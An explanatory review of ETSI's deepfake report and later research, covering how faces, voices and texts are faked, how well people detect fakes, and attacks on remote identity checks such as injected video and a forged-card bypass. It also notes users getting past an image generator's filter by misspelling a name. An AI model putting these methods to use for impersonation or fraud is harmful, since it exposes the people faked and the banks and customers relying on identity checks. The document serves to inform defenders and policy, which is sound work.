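# ETSI's report on deepfakes of faces, voices and texts (GR SAI 011)

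## What the report is and what standing it has

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Automated Manipulation of Multimedia Identity Representations* (GR SAI 011, 2023) is a 23-page report on deepfakes, which are faces, voices and writing faked with artificial intelligence (AI). It covers how deepfakes work, which attacks they make possible and what data and tools an attacker needs, and it ends with about two pages on countermeasures.

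ETSI is a standards body for telecommunications and computing, based in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. Mobile networks from GSM to 5G use its standards, and the EU recognises it as an official European standards organisation. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, research bodies and public authorities, according to the press release that announced the deepfake report (ETSI, 2023). GR SAI 011 is not a standard, though it can easily be mistaken for one because it carries ETSI's name.

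### Who wrote it and whom it binds

The deepfake report comes from ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence, which Scott Cadzow chaired. Most of ETSI's documents come from either Technical Committees or Industry Specification Groups. Technical Committees write the formal standards. Industry Specification Groups take up new technologies under lighter procedures, and their output helps to shape later standards, according to ETSI's *Technical groups*. According to an ETSI slide deck on its structure, only the committees may answer requests for standards from the EU, and organisations outside ETSI can join an Industry Specification Group if they sign an agreement. ETSI also tells prospective participants that voting rights in such a group can differ from the usual ones.

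GR stands for Group Report. ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* defines this as a document "containing only informative elements", which an Industry Specification Group approves for publication. Such a group can also issue a Group Specification, which may set technical requirements. A European Standard has higher standing and needs the approval of the national standards organisations. Because a Group Report sets no requirements, a bank or a social network has nothing in GR SAI 011 to comply with, and nobody can certify a product against it.

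The report's wording fits this status. Under "normative references", meaning documents a reader must follow in order to comply, ETSI writes only that such references are not applicable. The list of verbs with a fixed meaning leaves out "shall", which ETSI reserves for requirements. According to a disclaimer on the cover, the report gives the views of the members who took part in the group, not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. The report also carries a notice that nobody warrants its content as technically accurate, but ETSI prints the same notice in its other documents, so readers can infer little from it about this one.

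So the report's persuasiveness depends on its evidence, which consists of 88 references to machine-learning papers, think-tank studies, company pages and news stories from outlets such as Reuters, Forbes and Vice. The group reports no experiments of its own, so the reliability of each number depends on the paper it comes from.

### How the group drafted it

According to the change history at the back of the report, the group had a skeleton of the text in April 2022. It added the problem statement and the methods for faking voices and generating synthetic faces in May, the methods for manipulating video and the attack scenarios in June, and the material on text in July. The next entry is the first published version, in June 2023.

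That leaves eleven months without an entry, though the group clearly did a lot of work in that time. No entry mentions the chapters on the state of the art or countermeasures. The references include OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, from the end of 2022, and several items from 2023, among them a journalist's account of getting into a bank account with a cloned voice. The report therefore describes the field as of early 2023, with some older material from mid-2022.

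ETSI did not publicise the report until September 2023. Its website now dates the press release 5 September, but an older copy, ETSI (2023), is dated 7 September and has an extra opening paragraph.

### What counts as a deepfake

ETSI defines a deepfake as "manipulation of existing or creation of fake multimedia identity representation". A multimedia identity representation is data in video, audio or text that represents a person's identity or is linked to it. The definition doesn't mention AI, and only the scope clause limits the report to AI-based techniques. Read literally, the definition would cover a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that circulated on social media in 2020, slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Yet the report cites that video as an example of what people could do without AI.

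The group treats forgery as an old problem. People have attributed false words to others for millennia, and since the 2000s photo-editing programs have let them manipulate pictures in practically unlimited ways. According to the group, AI changes forgery by automating work that people used to do by hand, creating media from scratch, and allowing precise changes to sound and film without an audible or visible loss of quality.

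The report defines deepfakes of faces and voices by what somebody did to the media, regardless of intent. Benign uses therefore fall within the definition, and the report covers them in a short clause that the group labels a digression. Film-makers can show an actor who has died or visibly aged. Documentary makers can replace a witness's face with somebody else's instead of blurring it, which protects the witness while still showing the emotion, and they can do something similar with a voice. Developers of biometric systems need large collections of faces or voices for training, which European data protection law makes hard to assemble. The group says synthetic people may ease this problem.

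All of these are deepfakes in the report's sense. This broad definition is useful in a technical overview because the same software disguises the protected witness and produces the fraudulent video call. It would be a poor basis for a ban, which would also apply to the documentary maker.

ETSI concedes that there is no clear definition of a deepfake text. For its own purposes, the report counts a text as a deepfake if a machine generated it with "the intention to appear human and to spoof an entity", which may be a particular person, a company or an organisation. The group presumably included intent because language models write human-sounding prose by default, and without that condition every routine e-mail drafted with a chatbot might count. The condition also excludes other misuse of language models from the report, such as writing malware that keeps changing its own code.

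The group doesn't hold to this definition very strictly. The report's chapter on attacks includes fake product reviews and astroturfing, which means simulating a grassroots movement with many invented supporters. The made-up customer behind a fake review is not a specific person, company or organisation. One could stretch "entity" to cover such cases, but the simpler explanation is probably that the group had more kinds of harmful text in mind than its definition describes.

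The report does not cover manipulation of the visual or audio background alone, because this leaves the identity of the people involved unchanged. For example, if an editor used AI to add a cheering crowd to a genuine speech given in an empty hall, the result would not be a deepfake under this definition, even though it would mislead viewers about the speaker's popularity.

### The press release

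GR SAI 011 was not the first report on deepfakes, although ETSI called it a "World-First Report" in the headline of its press release. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, published by the European Parliamentary Research Service in July 2021, almost two years earlier, assessed the technical, societal and regulatory aspects of deepfakes and covered video, audio and text. The group's own references include a 2020 threat assessment of deepfakes by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. ETSI may have meant the first such report from a standards body, but the release contains no such qualification and no evidence for it.

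The release also overstates the group's standing by calling it the only standardization group that focuses on securing AI. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* makes the narrower claim that it is the "only ETSI standardization group" with that focus.

The report names many specific products, although the release also states that, in line with ETSI's guidelines, it does not address specific products or services. The chapter on tools covers the face-swapping programs FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab, the latter's real-time companion DeepFaceLive, the phone apps Reface, FaceApp and Avatarify, and the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs. ChatGPT appears in several places. ETSI also makes specific claims about some of these products, writing that DeepFaceLab provides a platform for sharing pornographic material and that laypeople can clone a voice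 with ElevenLabs from seconds to minutes of audio. Read charitably, the press office meant that the report neither endorses nor recommends products, which is true and is stated in the legal notices. The names help the reader by making the threat concrete, but they also date the text.

The last discrepancy, which is easier to miss, concerns changes to the visual or acoustic background. In the release, Cadzow mentions these last when describing what AI can do to audio and video, then says "Our ETSI Report proposes measures to mitigate them". Most of this comes nearly word for word from the report's problem statement. But the report's next sentence explains that background changes do not target anyone's identity, and the group sets them aside.

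### The German guidance

The ETSI report resembles the guidance on deepfakes published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI. Both cover faces, then voices, then texts, and both divide face forgery into swapping, reenactment and synthetic faces, and voice forgery into text-to-speech and voice conversion. The threats the BSI lists are also the subjects of ETSI's attack chapter, namely attacks on biometric systems, social engineering, disinformation and defamation. ETSI's text is much longer and has a separate chapter on data, tools, delay and how well people can spot a fake. The resemblance doesn't establish a common author. ETSI names no individual authors, and the BSI's guidance is not among the report's 88 references.

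### From group to committee

The group that wrote the report became a Technical Committee within months. ETSI (2023) announced the change in October 2023. It explained that under its rules an Industry Specification Group cannot take on work that falls under a standardisation request from the European Commission, and that the Commission was expected to request standards for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The new committee first met on 4 December 2023. Its members elected Cadzow as chair and adopted eleven work items, some from the old group (ETSI, 2023).

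The committee has not gained everything it hoped for from the change. Cadzow (2025) said in a May talk, *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, that ETSI had not been invited to address the request for AI Act standards.

The change gave the deepfake report a new number. ETSI promised in its activity report for 2023 to republish it under the committee's name, and did so in July 2024. Cadzow lists the new edition as TR (Technical Report) 104 062 V1.2.1. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, reproduces the new edition's scope in a catalogue of AI standards. The title and the wording of the scope are the same as in the 2023 report. Neither listing records what, if anything, the committee changed in the body of the text.

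A formal committee is now responsible for the deepfake report, but its legal standing has hardly changed, and it still obliges nobody to do anything. According to ETSI's overview of document types, a Technical Report contains explanatory material, and the committee that drafts it also approves it.

### The 2026 report on generative AI

The committee returned to deepfakes in January 2026 with TR 104 159, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), which was drafted from March to November 2025. This broader report also covers malicious code, spam, misinformation, false output from language models, leaks of confidential data and infringement of intellectual property. It surveys AI rules and voluntary codes as well, including those of Australia and Utah.

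The report uses the term "deepfake" loosely and doesn't define it in its formal list of terms. The main text describes deepfakes as videos, audio or images that seem real "but have been manipulated with AI". This description leaves out text, although a sentence just above it includes text among synthetic media. It also doesn't mention identity, so a video manipulated with AI to show a crowd in an empty hall would count as a deepfake.

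The reports differ more in the countermeasures they describe. GR SAI 011 mostly covers what the target of a deepfake, or the platform on which it appears, can do. TR 104 159 starts with the developers of the models, who can remove sexual images or pictures of public figures from the training data, make the model refuse certain requests, and check its output before the user sees it. ETSI acknowledges that a filter can't reliably tell satire from malice, and that anyone who downloads an open model can usually remove the safeguards. Safeguards can fail even in a closed service. Users of Microsoft Designer, for example, obtained sexually explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift by misspelling her name.

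For fakes already in circulation, TR 104 159 describes hash matching. A platform computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of a file it has identified as harmful and stores it in a shared database, and other platforms can then check their own files for the same hash. Such databases exist for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent. The method helps only after somebody has recognised the first copy, and two different files can occasionally produce the same hash. According to ETSI, when the method is used to remove non-consensual content, it works automatically only with images. Victims of a fake video or recording have to report it to the platform that hosts it, and many find the same material again on another site. The 2023 report does not cover removal. ETSI is also more sceptical in TR 104 159 about provenance data, the signed record of a file's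 origin.

The newer document does not make GR SAI 011 redundant, because it has no chapter on remote identity checks, on which GR SAI 011 offers specific advice. It nevertheless cites neither GR SAI 011 nor TR 104 062, although its 48 references include eight other ETSI documents. For deepfakes, the committee relied mainly on outside work, above all a 2024 discussion paper by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which it cites on prevention, detection and enforcement. It also cites the European Parliament's 2021 study, which came out before the "world-first" report.

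## How faces, voices and texts are faked

Most of the methods in ETSI's report use a neural network, which is a program that developers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. The network turns a picture or recording into numbers. Some of these numbers describe who the person is, and others describe the expression, the lighting or the words. The forger keeps some of them and replaces the rest, and a network turns the new combination back into a picture or a sound. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes many current systems in similar terms.

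### Face swaps

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in 2017 swapped the faces of celebrities into pornographic videos using a kind of neural network called an autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that code.

Suppose that person A appears in an existing video and the forger wants to give A the face of person B. The classic program, which the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) sets out, has one encoder $E$ for both people and a separate decoder for each, $D_A$ and $D_B$. During training, the software adjusts the networks until each person's pictures come out much as they went in:

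$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A$ and $D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B$

Because A and B share the encoder, the code comes to describe what their faces have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the light. The features that belong to one person end up in that person's decoder. To make the swap, the software encodes a frame of A and decodes it with the decoder for B:

$x_{swap} = D_B(E(x_A))$

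The result is B's face with A's expression and lighting. The software then adjusts the skin colour and blends the face into the frame. The forger doesn't need pictures of A and B with the same expression, but has to train the networks again for every new pair of people (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*).

To save time, a forger can start from a model already trained on a large collection of faces. ETSI warns that these models use a shared decoder and produce "identity bleeding", where the new face has features of both A and B. This is probably because a shared decoder can't be specific to B, so the code has to carry identity as well as expression, and the code for a frame of A includes some of A's features. ETSI also cites work that used one encoder for many people and a separate decoder for each person. The faces were more expressive than with only two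 people, but training time grew in proportion to the number of people.

Other programs need no training on B, because their developers have trained them once on a large database of faces. SimSwap uses a face-recognition network to turn a single photo of B into a list of numbers that describes B's identity, then feeds this list into the network that redraws A's face. FSGAN moves B's face into A's pose and expression, fills in the missing parts and blends the result into the frame. A single frontal photo shows little of B's profile, so errors can become visible when the head turns a lot. According to ETSI, the high-resolution swaps that attracted media attention up to 2023 generally still came from networks trained on both people.

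### Reenactment, synthetic faces and morphs

In face reenactment, the forger keeps the person's identity and changes the expression or the mouth. The software needs a video or photo of the target and a "driving" video of someone else. In a popular technique that BSI's *Deep Fakes* describes, the software builds a 3D model of the target's face, which the forger then controls with live video of their own face. A standard model of this kind treats the shape $S$ of a face as an average face plus two corrections:

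$S = \bar{S} + M_{id}\,\alpha + M_{exp}\,\beta$

The numbers in $\alpha$ describe how this person's face differs from the average, and those in $\beta$ describe the current expression. The two matrices $M$ convert these numbers into changes in shape. For a reenactment, the software keeps the target's $\alpha$, takes $\beta$ from the driving video and draws the new face into the original footage.

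Reenactment keeps the target's own skin and face outline, so the forger has less to hide than in a swap, and ETSI considers it often harder to spot. Gazis and colleagues add that single frames can look right while the geometry is inconsistent from one frame to the next. The forger also has to keep the original setting unless they alter the body or background.

A program can also generate a face that may belong to nobody. StyleGAN2, ETSI's main example, turns a list of random numbers into a portrait of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which developers train two networks against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photos. Each improves in response to the other until the generator's pictures closely resemble photos.

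A controlled change to the input numbers can make the face older or change its hair colour. But these attributes aren't fully separate, and ETSI notes that a large change to one can also alter the apparent gender. The same systems can reproduce a real person's face and then edit it. They can also merge the faces of several real people into a morph, a single face with biometric features of all of them.

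### Voices

A text-to-speech system usually turns a text, or a sequence of speech sounds, into audio in two steps. One network turns this input into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A second network, the vocoder, produces the audio from the spectrogram and fills in some detail that the chart leaves out. To imitate a particular person's voice, the system also uses a list of numbers that describes the speaker, much as SimSwap uses one for the face.

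Voice conversion starts from a recording of the forger instead of a text. It needs an extra component that separates the recording into content, timbre (the sound quality of the voice) and prosody (the rhythm and melody of the speech). The system can then replace the forger's timbre with the target's and keep the words. The result may have the target's voice but the forger's way of speaking. BSI lists this as a typical flaw of fake voices, which often copy the timbre well but put the accent or stress in the wrong place.

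### Texts and talking heads

Language models used for writing repeatedly compute which word is likely to come next and add it to the text. Most are transformers, a design from 2017 that relates each word of the input to every other word. Developers train the models on huge amounts of text and, in systems such as ChatGPT, adjust them further with human feedback. To imitate someone's writing, a forger only has to describe the task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, such as the person's e-mails.

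Forgers can combine these methods. For lip-syncing, a network redraws the mouth in an existing video to match a new recording. Another method lets the user change a few words by typing. Forgers can also make a talking head from a single photo, taking the head movements from a video and the mouth movements from a recording. ETSI doesn't expect such a face to be accurate from every angle. A more accurate version requires a 3D model, built by filming the person with several cameras at once.

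ETSI also imagines a "duplication attack", in which many fake copies of a politician call other politicians at the same time, so the victims have little chance to warn one another.

### What a forgery took in 2023

ETSI says a good face swap needs 500 to 1,000 frames or more, which is 20 to 40 seconds of video at 25 frames a second. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the material should show the face from different angles, in different light and with different expressions, so forty seconds of a newsreader looking into the camera would probably not be enough. The figure is a rule of thumb from practitioners, taken from a 2019 user guide for the program FaceSwap. The BSI recommends a few minutes of video, and used about five to ten minutes of each person for a demonstration with the face of its then president, Arne Schönbohm.

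ETSI reports that tools such as DeepFaceLab take 10 to 100 milliseconds per frame at a face resolution of around 250 pixels. It compares this delay only with that of an internet connection, which is similar, and concludes that a swap is hard to recognise by its delay. This is reasonable, but at the slow end of the range the frame rate could still reveal the swap. A camera that records 25 frames a second delivers one every 40 milliseconds. A program that takes 100 milliseconds and handles one frame at a time manages only ten frames a second, so the video would look jerky.

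Live voice conversion took longer, about 0.3 seconds. Most systems can't work live because they use the sound that comes after the moment they are converting, so researchers had to design versions that wait only briefly for it. In a video call with a fake face and voice, the forger would have to delay the picture by another 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to keep the lips in sync with the words.

ETSI considers seconds to minutes of speech enough to clone a voice, but this applies only to systems that developers have already trained on many other speakers. Without that training, good quality takes several hours of recordings, according to the BSI. Text was the cheapest to fake. Online services were free or cost a few cents per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), often required only a user account, and began writing within seconds.

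### What newer generators need

The chapter on video has aged the most, because it relies on autoencoders and GANs. In *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) could fairly call their autoencoder program the dominant tool for face swapping. Li and colleagues now describe diffusion models as the newer approach, with the best results for realism and for preserving identity. To train one, developers add noise to pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the steps. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided for example by a text. ETSI's report mentions diffusion only in the title of one reference, a paper about speech.

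A forger also no longer needs footage to edit. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, using seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The generators produced the whole scene from a written description or, in some cases, the first frame of a real video. ETSI advises viewers to look for flaws where the inserted face meets the rest of the picture, but a fully generated scene has no such border.

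The new method is slower than face swapping, though. On a single high-end graphics processor, the three openly available models took about 3, 12 and 33 minutes per clip, or roughly 36 to 400 times the length of the video. That is fast enough for a prepared video but not for a live call, where a face swap can be used. The other four of the seven generators were commercial services, which users can run without owning such hardware.

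Many newer voice systems work like language models, but predict the next small unit of sound instead of the next word. ETSI cites an early example of such a system but describes only the older design, which uses a spectrogram. It also says that a high-quality clone requires recordings of the target in the training data, which now looks too cautious. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone 220 people from two recordings each, and many listeners thought the clones were real.

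### Whether people notice fake voices

ETSI assesses fake voices by their Mean Opinion Score, the average of listeners' ratings of a recording's quality from 1 to 5. By 2022 the best system had matched real recordings on a collection of about 24 hours of one woman reading from books, but there was still a gap for harder material such as longer passages of conversation. A high score means that a voice sounds good, but the score doesn't measure whether listeners would take the voice for a particular person's or suspect a machine if asked.

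Later studies addressed these questions directly. In the test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners recognised about 61% of the clones as AI-generated and 67% of the real voices as real. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Their listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which probably made the task harder than with an ordinary voice message.

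It is harder to sound like a particular person. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to another group of listeners, who typically judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) found that the figure was only 59% for clones of public figures, each made from one short recording. But their listeners matched two real recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time, presumably because people sound different from one interview to the next. The clones therefore came fairly close to real recordings, although ETSI may still be partly right that cloning without training on the target loses some likeness.

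Müller and Choong (2026) made the most direct comparison over time in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* by repeating a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in 2021 (72.9%). They recognised 75.4% of the fakes from an older type of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1%.

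Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. They may be right, but experiments by Lavan and colleagues suggest another explanation. Listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the fakes were generic computer voices, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were voice clones. Better fakes in the game could therefore have lowered the scores for real voices even if players trust recordings in daily life as much as before.

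Practice seems to help a little. Players in the game, who learned the right answer after each clip, improved from 67% correct in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake voices but didn't improve their judgements.

### Whether people notice fake faces

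ETSI writes that fakes are becoming harder to recognise by eye but gives no percentage for faces. Studies of still pictures have since reached very different results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 85% among 1,664 people who judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports 54% for pictures of people from another generator, Midjourney.

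Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, as a forger would. Kim and Kim's collection was also two-thirds AI-generated, so if the trials had the same mix, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Pavão's figure is probably the better guide to deliberate deception. It also fits earlier research. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies of fake face pictures, and in five of them untrained people did little better than chance.

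There is evidence that knowing a person's face does not help people spot a deepfake of it. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants had only 23% accuracy on high-quality deepfake videos of familiar people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* suggests that image generators draw celebrities better than other people because their training data presumably contain more pictures of celebrities. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces have an advantage in detecting AI-generated ones.

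For video, Shykula and colleagues compared their new clips with two collections of older types of fake, such as face swaps and talking heads. People recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections, but only 52.6% of the new ones. Participants saw the new clips without sound, so they could not use clues such as a mismatch between lips and voice.

Participants could see some difference between real and AI videos, but they missed nearly half of the fakes. They called 52.6% of the AI videos fake, which the researchers describe as "near chance". That description is too pessimistic, because participants also judged 76% of the real videos correctly and called only 24% of them fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about 24% of the AI videos fake too. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, their overall accuracy would be about 64%.

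### Whether people notice machine-written texts

ETSI reports that people detected texts by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with an accuracy of only 52%. It doesn't mention that guessing would give 50%, so a reader could think people caught about half of the fakes and made few other mistakes.

The test is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had the model write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans read either the real article or the generated one under each headline. They chose one of five answers, ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers left out the "I don't know" answers and counted how many of the others were right.

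To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers ran the same test with a deliberately bad model, and accuracy rose to 86%. They also repeated the test with articles of about 500 words, since longer texts give readers more clues, and accuracy for GPT-3's articles was again 52%.

ETSI expected people to get worse at telling machine-written text from human writing as models improved, but their accuracy was already close to chance. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell human writing from that of six language models. This was true even of models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A forger can therefore use a far smaller model than in 2020, when GPT-3 came out with 175 billion parameters.

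Both tests used news articles, and neither measured whether a text could pass as the work of a particular person. ETSI's definition of a deepfake text is about impersonation, so the 52% is weak evidence of whether an employee would recognise a fake e-mail from a manager whose style they know.

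## Attacks on identity checks and payment approvals, and the defences against them

Some organisations use a face or a voice as formal proof of identity. In many European countries a customer can open a bank account by video, and some banks recognise callers by their voice before carrying out a transaction. People also rely on faces and voices informally, for example when an accountant recognises the boss's voice on the phone and makes the requested payment. ETSI discusses attacks on the formal checks under biometric authentication and those on the informal checks under social engineering, which means deceiving a person instead of breaking a system.

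This division is useful because the defences differ. A bank can redesign its video check to make it harder to fool, but nobody designed the accountant's check, and the accountant may not be aware of making it.

### How a remote identity check works

Remote identity proofing means establishing someone's identity over the internet. It costs banks less than a meeting at a branch and helps them comply with anti-money-laundering rules, which require them to know their customers. Early versions relied on photos that customers sent in. Anyone with a photo-editing program could easily fake these, so most providers now use video.

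*Remote Identity Proofing*, published in December 2023 by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), describes the usual steps of a remote identity check. The applicant films their face, and either films their identity document or lets the phone read its chip. The device sends the data to the provider. Software, trained staff or both then check that the face belongs to a live person, that the document is genuine, and that the face matches the photo in the document.

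Attackers can feed false data into an identity check at several points. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a forged card or a screen playing a fake video. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the stream. Attackers can also break into the provider's systems, for example to replace a stored photo or change the final decision. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) lists nine points of attack in a biometric system. Two are presentation and injection, and the other seven are largely a matter of ordinary IT security.

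A deepfake alone doesn't get an attacker through an identity check, because the attacker also needs a way to deliver it. ETSI's TS 119 461, *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), states this explicitly. GR SAI 011 leaves it out, explaining how to make a fake face but never distinguishing presentation attacks from injection attacks.

The distinction between presentation and injection attacks existed in 2023. According to Carta, the French agency ANSSI had required tests against both in a certification scheme since 2021. But the vocabulary was still unsettled. ANSSI and BSI's 2023 paper counted a manipulated video filmed from a screen as an injection attack, while their *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, from July 2025, classed it as a presentation attack.

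A defence against one kind of attack may not work against the other. Carta reports that the best current systems easily recognise a filmed screen, but an injected video involves no screen. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* (July 2026) describe presentation attacks as generally manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can reuse that method.

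It is hard to say how common injection attacks are. Carta cites a 783% increase in 2024, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells defences against them, and without a starting number the percentage is little help in judging how often they happen.

### The attack on German video identification

ETSI gives one example of a successful attack on video checks. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, got past them by applying what the report calls deepfake methods to identity documents. ANSSI and BSI say more precisely that the attackers used computer graphics to change the information on the document, with "quite simple preparations and little effort".

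The attack ETSI cites used a forged card rather than a forged face. A card shown on video arguably fits ETSI's broad definition of a deepfake, since it is data linked to a person's identity. But the chapter on methods covers only faces, voices and texts, and the advice on video checks concerns the person in front of the camera. The report has no specific advice on checking the document.

This is a serious omission, because identity documents are hard to check by video. ANSSI and BSI point out that they were designed mainly for face-to-face inspection. An official at a counter can feel raised printing, look at the card under ultraviolet light and examine tiny lettering, but most of this is lost in an ordinary video.

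### Challenges and delays

For video checks, ETSI mainly recommends challenge-response, which means asking the applicant to do something unpredictable that a fake is likely to render badly, such as making a particular movement or passing an object through the picture. A prerecorded video can't follow a new instruction, and a live face swap may show errors when something covers part of the face. ANSSI and BSI recommend random challenges for similar reasons.

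ETSI cites no tests of this method and considers it "very likely" that attackers with enough effort and resources will manage to fake the requested actions too. By 2025, face-swapping software could already react to instructions in real time, as ETSI noted in TS 119 461. Challenges still exclude simple recordings and force attackers to spend more effort and resources, but a provider that relies on them alone remains vulnerable to well-equipped attackers.

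GR SAI 011 also leaves out the problem of honest applicants being mistaken for attackers. In TS 119 461, ETSI measures both this error and missed attacks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine applicants that it classifies as attackers.

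If 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, a system with an APCER of 10% and a BPCER of 2% stops nine of them but also rejects about 200 honest people, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. A stricter challenge may catch the tenth attacker but turn away many more customers. ETSI sets no maximum for either rate, but providers must set their own targets, at least as strict as the industry's best practice. They must meet the APCER target, while ETSI only recommends that they meet the BPCER target. At least one version of the check must also be accessible to people with disabilities, some of whom may be unable to perform a given movement.

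ETSI also suggests measuring how long the applicant takes to respond, since a long delay can be a sign of heavy computation. But the report also finds that face swaps are hard to spot by their delay. The method is more promising for voices, because live voice conversion took about 0.3 seconds, though people's reaction times to an instruction probably vary by more than that. A long pause may justify another question, but it would be weak grounds for rejecting someone. ANSSI and BSI's list of what video systems must integrate includes random challenges and the detection of both kinds of attack, but not delay measurement.

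### Requirements for providers

TS 119 461 comes from ETSI's committee on electronic signatures, not from the group that wrote the deepfake report. The current version, V2.1.1, appeared in February 2025. Unlike GR SAI 011, it contains requirements, which apply to identity checks for "trust services", such as issuing the certificates behind electronic signatures. ETSI says the document could be useful more widely, but a bank that checks a customer's identity only to open an account is outside its formal scope.

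Under these requirements, the provider must film the applicant's face during the check and can't accept a video recorded beforehand. It must detect presentation attacks and look for generated or manipulated faces. It must also ensure that "neither the applicant nor an external attacker can undetectably inject" a recorded or generated video.

ETSI also sets rules for physical documents shown to the camera. A still photo is not enough. The provider has to verify at least three security features, and at least two of them must be optically variable, like a hologram that changes with the viewing angle. Software may not approve such a document without a trained person taking part. These rules address the kind of attack the Chaos Computer Club carried out, although a camera still can't capture some security features.

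Providers must also have an accredited laboratory test their detection of presentation and injection attacks by the end of 2026, and at least every two years after that. For Extended identity proofing, the higher of ETSI's two levels, they must account for highly skilled attackers with significant resources. According to GR SAI 011, such attackers can be expected to get past challenge-response.

The injection tests follow CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from CEN, another European standards body. According to Carta, who edited the specification and directs a laboratory that does such testing, testers look for an attack that gets through, try to reproduce it, and then rate it with a fixed method. The three levels differ in the number of attacks and days of testing they require. A pass is therefore evidence about the attacks the laboratory tried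 in the time it had, and Carta says that no system is invulnerable.

The tests are still new. ANSSI and BSI complained in July 2025 that test specifications were "neither widely available nor harmonised across Europe", and that auditors could interpret the requirements differently. One laboratory, iBeta, began offering the injection tests only in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), about half a year before ETSI's deadline.

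ISO is developing an international version, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which was still a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update reports that publication is planned for 2027. ISO's separate standard for testing deepfake detectors, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an earlier stage.

EU law is making some of these defences compulsory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes TS 119 461 V2.1.1 the reference standard for identity checks before a provider issues a qualified certificate, the kind used for the EU's most trusted electronic signatures. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027. By that date, a laboratory or national authority must also have tested the provider's defences against forged documents. ANSSI and BSI had asked for criteria for such tests because no standard existed, but the regulation does not specify how to run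 the tests.

The rules also affect the European digital identity wallet, an app for official identity data that every member state must provide. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* set reference standards for remote sign-up. According to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes, EUDI*, remote sign-up will require injection defences that have passed the tests at the highest level.

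### What a document's chip proves

ANSSI and BSI want providers to read the document's chip wherever possible instead of filming the card. Passports and many identity cards have a chip that stores the holder's details, photo and a digital signature. The issuing state computes the signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Changing even one letter of the name would make the verification fail, so a valid signature proves that the state issued exactly these data, however well an attacker can fake images of the card.

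The signature doesn't prove that the passport is present, because a copy of the data has the same valid signature. ANSSI and BSI warn that with some passports an attacker could record the data once and reuse them. To prevent this, the chip has to support active authentication or chip authentication. In active authentication, the reader sends a new random number and the chip answers using a secret key that never leaves the chip. This is also a form of challenge-response, but better image generators don't help an attacker pass it.

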